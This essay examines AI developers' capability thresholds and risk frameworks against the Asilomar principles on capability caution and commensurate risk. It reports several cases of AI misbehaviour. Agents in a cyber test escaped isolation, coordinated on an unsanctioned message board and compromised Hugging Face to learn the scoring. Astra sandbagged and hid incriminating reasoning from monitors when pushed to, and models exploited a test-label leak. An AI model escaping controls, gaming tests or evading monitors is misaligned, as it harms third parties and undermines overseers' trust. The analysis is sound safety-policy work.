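OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. It planned to extend access to defenders through Daybreak Blue, its programme for trusted users. It also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to get round this training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each such request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past the model (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to check for misuse, and the model refuses a wider range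 of requests from accounts that the company considers high-risk.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack something on its own initiative, using the hardest tasks from the kind of test that had led to the Hugging Face incident and adding tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement in one simulated setting. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to its technical account of the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

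The safeguards also hindered people with no bad intentions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported on 10 August that many defenders already faced high refusal rates from frontier models. That day OpenAI introduced a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted. Before Astra's release, the company warned that its monitoring might also interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Restricting Astra's cyber functions would keep some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems while attackers increasingly used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

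A safeguard against one attack can make another more likely, which complicates the choice between needless safeguards and missed danger. If defenders fix fewer security flaws because they can't use the best model, attackers with other tools will have more flaws to exploit. Giving vetted defenders access reduces the problem, but only for organisations that can pass the vetting. Biological safeguards raise a similar difficulty on a smaller scale, because far fewer people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens than need help securing a computer.

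### An outside test of Astra

Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra and reached a somewhat different conclusion from OpenAI's. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes a sharp rise in cyber capability. The model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses across a range of targets, and Irregular thought attackers using it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the company did not observe successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% on evasion, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

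OpenAI's threshold requires success against hardened systems, so Irregular's result alone might have left Astra at High. But OpenAI's experts saw it defeat a hardened browser and operating system. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since "hardened" covers a wide range of defences and a model can defeat some and not others. The burden of proof matters here because a company that acted only on proof could have cited a result like Irregular's as a reason to wait. If it has to rule the ability out instead, it can't dismiss its own experts' successes just because someone else saw failures.

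A model can also reach OpenAI's threshold by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a goal. Testers can look for this ability in a simulated network without endangering a real one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds such networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far a model gets through a chain of attacks on its own. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists several things the ranges lack, including active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. A model that succeeded in one might still fail against an organisation whose security staff were watching.

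### A threshold met in advance

OpenAI rated a model that it had already built, but Anthropic relied on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models when it declared a threshold met in November 2026. The threshold concerned a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Anthropic made the declaration in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November ahead of a planned share sale.

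The policy allows this. Zinner notes that Anthropic has to act if it comes to "observe or expect" the doubling, and that AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it. A doubling that came only from more staff or computing power would not count. The day before the filing, the company published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The system card is compatible with the filing because it covers a single model, while the filing is about where Anthropic's research is going.

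There is a good argument for counting expected acceleration in research as well as observed acceleration. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they reveal an acceleration only after it has begun. On 26 October Anthropic told investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened to it before. A developer that waited to observe a doubling before acting would probably act too late.

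This is also the closest any of the cases comes to principle 19, which is about future AI capabilities. The decisions on Opus 4 and Astra concerned the limits of existing models. A company can be careful about every model it tests and still plan as though the next one will be much the same. Other cases involved later models less directly. OpenAI held back training runs for Astra's successors, and Google DeepMind's early warnings are meant to give it time to prepare for a more capable model.

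But Anthropic's finding is difficult to check. The filing doesn't specify the future models, the acceleration the company expects from them, or its timing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors therefore learned about the crossing from a long financial document, and anyone who followed only the safety pages could have missed it. The company said it was still evaluating the finding's implications and that more reports would follow.

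### Are the companies consistent?

Anthropic might have reached its November conclusion sooner if it had applied the test it used for Opus 4. In its public risk report that August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its work considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate of a speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

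METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. No one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of only 0.1, there would be about a 38% chance that the true figure exceeded 2. That chance is lower if the estimate is biased upwards, as Anthropic suspected. But if Anthropic could treat such a chance as ruled out for research acceleration, it would have had little reason to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4.

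Outsiders who examined the evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't, which falls short of ruling it out. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra argued from METR's public findings and Anthropic's policy that the company had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hadn't seen the unredacted report.

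The threshold for the pace of progress is an early warning, meant to start preparations before anyone is certain, so a doubtful case seems like a good occasion to use it. Anthropic might reply that a model that can help a novice make a weapon is dangerous as soon as someone uses it, while research that is 2.01 times as fast is hardly more dangerous than research that is 1.99 times as fast. This is a fair point about the exact number, but it doesn't remove the reason to prepare early.

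Convenience may also explain some of the difference. By May 2025 Anthropic had ASL-3 safeguards ready to activate, and they affected only a small share of users. Nobody has an equally simple remedy for research that is moving too fast. OpenAI's record is more consistent, because it acted on doubt about both biology and cybersecurity and accepted a delay in the second case. But OpenAI alone decides which doubts count, so its record would look just as consistent if it had wrongly ruled out a dangerous capability without saying so.

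Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he no longer takes such documents literally. He expects a developer to change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though a model had crossed if it is obviously risky but technically falls short. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. Otherwise, outsiders have to trust the company's judgement about each model, which committing in advance was supposed to make unnecessary.

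### Who checks that an ability is absent

The developer made the finding in each of these cases. Outsiders could examine some of the evidence, usually because the developer let them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic showed METR the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 hadn't passed its ASL-4 threshold for autonomy.

METR had much more access in the autumn of 2026, when it studied how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. It saw the private version of the August report and extensive other data. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's account, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).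 Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

That reason is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But readers have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion. A second reviewer with the same access would be a more useful check than a fuller summary from METR.

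Outsiders can check a finding that a model has a dangerous capability more easily than a finding that it lacks one. If a developer reports that its model can break into a hardened browser, another expert can see whether the attack works. The reliability of a report that a model can't do something depends on how well the testers drew out its abilities and whether the model was trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, disclosed that the model could underperform in tests undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. Astra was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour, and less likely to include incriminating information there.

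These tests showed that Astra can hide its skills, not that it is inclined to. It hid them because OpenAI had set up the tests that way, and it broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The possibility that Astra is holding back hardly affects its cybersecurity rating, because it had already done enough to count as Critical. That possibility matters more in biology and AI self-improvement, where OpenAI has not rated Astra Critical and a low score could be part of the reason. As models get better at concealing their abilities, developers will be able to rule out less by testing them, and the rule will require safeguards for more models even if dangerous abilities are no more common.

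## Capabilities above the highest level or outside the list

The "cannot rule out" rule protects people only from abilities that a developer has already described and decided to test for. The Capability Caution principle covers all future AI capabilities, so a framework can fall short of it if its highest level is below what models can do or if its list omits a dangerous ability.

### Anthropic's undefined levels

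On the first point, Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 came close to the principle. The company defined ASL-2, which applied to its models at the time, and ASL-3. It promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and to do the same at each later level. It thought that detailed rules for much more capable models would be out of date before anyone needed them. This scale has no top, because the company should always have defined the next level before a model reaches it, without having to guess how many levels there will be.

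The promise was useful only if Anthropic wrote each definition in time. A level consists of an ability that triggers it and the safeguards it then requires, and Anthropic made more progress defining the abilities. When it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had already set thresholds for ASL-4 and tested the model against them, but it hadn't fully specified the ASL-4 safeguards. A model that crossed one of those thresholds would have triggered requirements that were still incomplete.

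In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced this ladder with a list of specific capabilities and the safeguards planned for each. Anthropic still had not defined most of the ASL-4 safeguards by then, so it had kept only part of its promise.

### The top of OpenAI's scale

The highest level on OpenAI's scale has always been "critical". In 2023 the company planned to score each model before and after adding safeguards, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. It would release only models that scored medium or lower with their safeguards, and would continue to develop only those that scored high or lower. If a model scored critical before safeguards, OpenAI therefore couldn't develop it further until safeguards lowered its score to high, or release it until they lowered its score to medium.

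The 2025 version removed the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no part in its work. A halt at Critical now lasts only until the company has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard. This rule is easier to satisfy than the old one because OpenAI can end a halt by writing its own standard and meeting it, and no longer has to show that the protected model has dropped to a lower level.

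Astra was the first test of the rule, and OpenAI released it two days after confirming the Critical rating. OpenAI has no higher rating, so a more capable successor would get the same one, though Astra's results leave plenty of room for improvement. In the browser test described in OpenAI's system card, Astra needed 29 hours to break into a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest.

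The gap is clearer for AI self-improvement. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of progress that takes four weeks instead of about 20. At fifty times the 2024 pace, the same progress would take less than three days. Both cases would be rated Critical, even though people could review the research between generations at the slower pace and would barely have time to start at the faster one.

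OpenAI could reply that its top level, Critical, has no upper limit, so the company hasn't assumed that AI will stop there, and its advisory group has to consider how capable a model is when it judges the safeguards. That satisfies the wording of principle 19. But the advantage of a threshold is that the developer decides what to do before the model exists, when it has no finished product to sell. OpenAI has made no further decisions in advance for models past the Critical threshold, so it has to work out which safeguards are sufficient as each new model arrives.

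### How an ability gets onto the list

OpenAI tracks an ability, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm reaches the framework's minimum for casualties or economic damage.
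- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

The company took these criteria partly from Meta's framework. Four of them describe the danger. Measurability also depends on the state of testing, so a danger can fail that criterion simply because nobody has yet worked out how to test for it.

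In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks from its tracked list to a new group called Research Categories, which covers abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the criteria for tracking. Its reasons included that it can't fully study weapons development outside a classified setting and that fissile material is hard to obtain. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones, and it still trains its models to refuse requests for help with either kind of weapon. But it no longer has a nuclear threshold that would require particular safeguards before a release.

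OpenAI also no longer has a threshold for autonomous replication. In 2023 it would have rated a model with this capability Critical, but by 2025 it considered the threat models "not yet sufficiently mature" for a tracked category. Its listed response is now to make autonomous replication a tracked category, so OpenAI would start writing the rule when, with a threshold in place, there would already have been a set response.

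The measurability criterion therefore conflicts with the rule OpenAI applied to Astra, which adds safeguards when test results leave doubt about an ability. If the company can't yet test for an ability at all, no safeguards follow automatically, even though the doubt is greater. If principle 19 has any practical force, it ought to apply most strongly to the abilities people know least about.

The exclusion is partial, because some Research Categories affect how OpenAI handles other dangers. If a model is High or Critical in a tracked area and can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that those safeguards would still work. It also has to account for the possibility that a model deliberately underperforms in tests. Both rules cover only abilities that make a listed danger worse, so they wouldn't apply to a model whose only dangerous ability was unlisted.

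Measurable and unmeasurable capabilities are also harder to separate than the criterion suggests. Biology is a tracked area, but OpenAI found it difficult to set passing scores for its three new tests of Critical ability, and relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. An older test asked models to pick out the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target, without stating that there was only one. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". OpenAI has retired that test. It would be unreasonable to demand much better measurements of replication or persuasion than the company has for biology.

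### The removal of persuasion

Persuasion was one of the four areas that OpenAI tracked in 2023. At the Critical level, a model would be able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests. One of OpenAI's persuasion tests compared its models' arguments with arguments people had posted on ChangeMyView, an internet forum where users invite others to change their opinions.

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said the framework was for risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, which persuasion didn't. It thought many of the problems persuasion raises needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI would continue to study how persuasive its models were, prohibit their use for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations. It was also supporting state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

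Fortune collected reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was putting revenue first. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that the danger depends on who is exposed, and mentioned children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously found the decision reasonable because malicious persuasion is hard to test for before release and can be dealt with through terms of use.

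OpenAI could have dropped the lower persuasion levels and kept a threshold for the extreme case. It is right that persuasion is unlike the other areas. A single propaganda message rarely kills anyone, and other people can answer it. Even if an AI campaign swung an election, voters could usually choose differently next time, so the harm would be neither instantaneous nor irremediable. But the old Critical level described a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Someone using such a model could persuade a laboratory worker to hand over a pathogen, or help a politician win an election and then abolish the next one.

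A ban on political campaigning also differs from a threshold because it restricts how people use a model that is already available. It doesn't require OpenAI to find out how persuasive the model is before release. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added its level for harmful manipulation five months later. The two companies have similar models and similar definitions of severe harm, but they disagree about whether this danger belongs on the list, which suggests that the criteria leave a lot to judgement.

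### Unknown risks

OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It promised to continually look for and analyse "unknown unknowns", categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. This provision came closest in spirit to Capability Caution, but it required only a search and set no safeguards for a model whose dangers OpenAI didn't understand.

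The 2025 version starts from a different premise, that "a limited number of AI capabilities" could create new risks of severe harm. Its account of how the company chooses categories no longer includes the standing search for unknown ones. The company still reviews its tracked areas periodically and when it learns something significant, and it can use the Research Categories for dangers that are only partly understood.

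The new premise may be true, since very few of the things a model can do could kill thousands of people. But some of those few may still be unknown, and the framework protects people only if OpenAI has found nearly all of them. This is an assumption about the variety of future AI capabilities, whereas principle 19 is about assumptions regarding their upper limits. Both call for caution because nobody has evidence about what future systems will be able to do.

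### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents caused harm in July 2026, when the framework's strictest rules did not yet apply to any model. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that they got round the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, as well as Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

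METR investigated the incident and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

None of the models involved had a Critical rating. Cybersecurity was on OpenAI's list, so the company had foreseen this kind of danger, but it hadn't expected it from those models at that stage. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the frontier training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous, and hadn't covered every run in which a model used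 tools.

The test itself added to the danger because OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test fully for cyber risks. OpenAI tested the safeguards it was using in its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the break-in. A framework that concentrates on safeguards before release can therefore leave a model least protected while its developer is finding out how dangerous it is. For later tests with ExploitGym, OpenAI used a version that stays offline throughout.

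The number of agents matters as well. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, and testers usually examine one copy or a small team. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents in its expert-led tests, less than a tenth of the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents that share what they learn may manage something that a smaller group can't, even if each one is below the threshold.

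The break-in doesn't show that OpenAI's framework failed at its stated purpose, because it killed nobody and no one has estimated the damage at anywhere near hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that treated every security breach as a catastrophe would find it hard to do any research. But the break-in is a warning that harm can happen earlier than OpenAI planned for. The company expected a model to show a dangerous ability in a test, receive a rating and then get stronger safeguards, but here the harm occurred during the test. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

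### Limits on general capability

By August, OpenAI thought it needed to go beyond its framework. It proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This rule would apply whether or not the model had reached a threshold for a listed danger.

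Two months later, on 30 November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want all the leading laboratories to share these limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

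They argue for a general limit because safeguards against particular harms may not be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". No list of dangerous tasks would capture this risk, because it comes from the overall difference in ability between AI and people.

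As a measure, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words (or parts of words) that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. At one in five, its perplexity would be 5, and perfect prediction would give 1. OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

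Unlike a threshold for biological weapons, a limit on perplexity would not require anyone to imagine how the harm might happen, so it could stop a model with a dangerous ability that no one had thought of. It would also be hard for a company to drop a single inconvenient danger from it, as OpenAI did with persuasion. But the limit would stop harmless models too. A model could cross it by predicting poetry and legal contracts unusually well, without being any more help to someone who wanted to make a weapon.

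Perplexity would miss some dangers too. It measures what a model has learned from text, but much of what an AI agent can do comes from later training, tools and the number of copies working together. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, which didn't make them better at predicting text. A perplexity score also depends on the text used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI measured how well its models predict the company's own code, which its competitors don't have. A limit shared by several laboratories would need a common text that none of them had trained on.

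Altman and Brockman think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That would already be a demanding condition. The UK AI Security Institute tested how well Astra does mathematics without writing out its reasoning, which leaves monitors no reasoning to read. Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that take under 4. The institute didn't test whether Astra evades monitors, and thought its figure might be too high if the model had already seen some of the problems. OpenAI got a more encouraging result when it asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while doing programming work. A monitor that could see everything caught Astra every time. A regulator with both results could reasonably conclude that people can still monitor Astra or that they can't, so the condition would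 need an agreed test.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", which goes a little too far. If nobody knew how to build the safeguards, a rule requiring a developer to demonstrate them before proceeding could delay a model for years. But Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The 2023 pause letter, which Altman had found too imprecise to sign, at least set its limit at GPT-4.

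The proposal also changes what "limit" means. Under Principle 19, people should not assume that AI's abilities will stop growing at some level. OpenAI now wants developers to stop increasing those abilities until they can show that continuing is safe. These ideas are compatible, and the proposal makes little sense without the principle, because there would be no reason to impose a limit if AI were going to reach a natural one first. The proposal does conflict with Banavar's 2017 wish for AI without artificial limits.

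### Why a short list is useful

A strong argument for a finite list is that people can check whether a company has followed it. If a developer promises to test whether its models can help with biological weapons and to publish the results, outsiders can see whether it did so and argue about the quality of the tests. But nobody can tell that a developer has broken a promise to guard against every danger until something goes wrong. Outsiders can't yet check compliance with OpenAI's proposed general limits in the way they can with a finite list.

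A short list also allows deeper testing. One measured part of the automated search for ways past Astra's cyber and biological safeguards would have taken a single standard AI chip about 200,000 hours, or roughly 23 years, not counting the computing used by the attacking models. If OpenAI spread the same effort over thirty dangers, it would examine each much less thoroughly.

False alarms would also multiply. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless model, and the tests are independent. With three tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

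1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%,

but with thirty it is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

Most harmless models would then need safeguards or further study. The company would be tempted to raise the scores that trigger these measures until harmless models no longer reached them, and it would then be more likely to miss a real danger.

These are good reasons to keep the list of detailed tests short, but they don't justify ignoring the dangers that aren't on it. Isolation and monitoring can limit the damage from an ability that nobody has predicted, because they restrict what a model can reach and record what it does. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Because that rule depends on a model's general capability, it would have covered a test like the one in July even if nobody had foreseen that the agents would attack Hugging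 Face.

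## Setting safeguards in proportion to the possible harm

Once a developer has chosen which dangers to track, it must decide how much effort each one deserves. Under the Risks principle, the effort should be "commensurate" with expected impact, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Developers and lawmakers have since quantified the size of harms, but very few have estimated their probability.

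### How much harm counts

In a footnote to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI explains that it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". The Asilomar principle also uses the word "commensurate", but OpenAI's rule differs because it is based on the damage and not its probability.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. It sets no general figure for such harm, but for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons it specifies consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from the pandemic in 2020 and 2021.

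California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both laws on the most advanced AI models, have much lower and more exact bars.

| Policy or law | Term | People harmed | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (2025) | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | Catastrophic risk | No general figure; COVID-19 is the yardstick for novel weapons | No figure |
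| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in property damage in one incident |
| RAISE Act (as amended in 2026) | Catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |

The two laws match because New York adopted California's definition when it amended its act. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Under both laws, the harm must also result from a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

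The single-incident requirement excludes some large harms. If 20 poisoners each used an AI model to kill 10 people in unrelated attacks, 200 people would die without any one attack reaching California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed a model law that would close this gap by counting harm per event or over any 12-month period. Its threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

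The proposal would also make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for such harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. In theory, this makes effort proportional to expected impact without a regulator calculating anything. A developer facing a 1% chance of a $10 billion claim has an expected cost of $100 million, so it gains by spending up to that amount to remove the danger. But no company can pay more than it owns, and no one could sue after human extinction, so strict liability gives too weak an incentive to prevent the largest catastrophes.

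These definitions determine which risks count as catastrophic, but not how much effort each risk deserves. An accident that kills 60 people and a pandemic that kills 60 million are both catastrophic under SB 53, and a developer has to explain in its published framework how it manages the risk of either. Developers use capability thresholds in these frameworks to determine which safeguards a model needs.

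### What a capability threshold leaves out

The expected toll from misuse of a model can be written as

expected deaths per year = *A* × *m* × *s* × *d* × *L*,

where *A* is the number of people who attempt an attack in a year, *m* is the share of them who get the model's help despite its safeguards, and *s* is the amount by which this help raises their chance of success. *L* is the number of deaths a successful attack would cause if nobody responded, and *d* is the share of those deaths that doctors, police and other defenders fail to prevent.

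A dangerous-capability evaluation measures only *s*. The earlier example, in which a model's help to 100 attackers added 2,000 expected deaths, assumed that all 100 got the help and that nobody limited the damage. If safeguards stop 95 of them from getting help, the added deaths fall to 100. If a vaccine then saves half the victims, they fall to 50, though the model's capability is the same in all three cases.

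The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers shows how much access matters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people who rated or tested the company's models through outside vendors could use them without the blocking classifiers from May 2025 to April 2026. Many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so nobody could find the conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

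When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent. Of the 1,197 transcripts the model flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but changed its rating of the chemical and biological risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". The models hadn't become more capable since then, but the company had learned that *m* was higher than it had thought, which no capability test could have shown.

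Developers still have good reason to assess capability first. If *s* is zero, the whole product is zero, no matter how many attackers there are or how weak the safeguards are. Developers can also test *s* before release, while *A* depends on the intentions of strangers. Reaching a capability threshold is therefore a sensible trigger for studying a model more closely, but a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

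One of Anthropic's current thresholds depends on how AI systems are used as well as what they can do. It applies to systems that organisations rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and in secret. A company could keep a very capable model below this threshold by giving it less access. Anthropic therefore heads its column of thresholds "Capability or usage threshold".

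### Limits on risk

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and size of the harm that a regulator or developer will accept. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed one for industrial accidents, under which the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people would be intolerable if its estimated chance exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses almost the same number of people but sets no limit on the probability.

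Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made the first full case for such limits on AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A limit on risk concerns the harm itself, so it gives developers a principled basis for decisions that a list of worrying abilities lacks. However, Koessler and her co-authors considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators should ultimately set the limits, and that risk estimates could be used more directly as they improved.

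In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI developed the second step in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Under the framework, a developer chooses how much risk it will tolerate, then pairs each level of dangerous ability with a level of protection that should keep the risk below that limit.

A simple calculation shows how this gives "commensurate" a definite meaning. Let *H* be the expected deaths per year without safeguards, *T* the most that society will accept, and *b* the share of attackers the safeguards stop. The remaining toll is *H* × (1 − *b*), so the safeguards are good enough if

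*b* ≥ 1 − *T*/*H*.

With *H* at 2,000 and *T* at 10, the safeguards must stop 99.5% of attackers. If a new model's help is ten times as effective, *H* rises to 20,000 and the safeguards must stop 99.95%. As the danger grows, the share of attackers who get through must fall by the same factor. An ordinary capability threshold has only one or two steps, so a developer could apply the same safeguards to both models.

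The main objection is that nobody knows *H*. Suppose four of the factors in the product each have a 90% range from a tenth of the best guess to ten times it, and the errors are independent. The product is then uncertain by a factor of 10^√4, or 100, in each direction. If the central estimate is 10 deaths a year, the range is 0.1 to 1,000. A developer could choose reasonable-looking inputs that put its model on either side of almost any limit.

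This is a serious problem for a rule that decides on releases, but it isn't a reason to take less care. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the expected impact, which is the average over all the possibilities, is about 500 deaths a year. That is fifty times the central estimate, because the very bad cases raise the average far more than the very good ones lower it. Doubt about the numbers can therefore call for more effort under the Risks principle. But the average depends heavily on extreme cases that are hard to check, which is close to Lin's complaint that large numbers break the formula.

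Capability thresholds are uncertain too, because they rest on rough guesses about harm. Companies don't publish those guesses, so outsiders can't correct them. The approach Koessler and her co-authors proposed is probably the best for now, provided that companies publish the risk limits and the assumptions that connect them to the tests.

Anthropic has moved part of the way there, but its standard is in words rather than numbers. In February 2026 it dropped its lists of controls for future models, which it had found too rigid. For weapons that already exist, it recommends that each developer make "a strong argument" that its products or stolen weights will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This limits the increase in probability, but "significantly" could mean a doubling, which matters little if the chance was one in a billion, or a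 rise of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal. Anthropic admits that companies may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment.

### One certain death or a small chance of 10,000

Imagine two AI systems. One will certainly cause one death every year. The other has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing 10,000 deaths. Their expected tolls are the same:

1 × 1 = 1 death a year, and

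0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 death a year.

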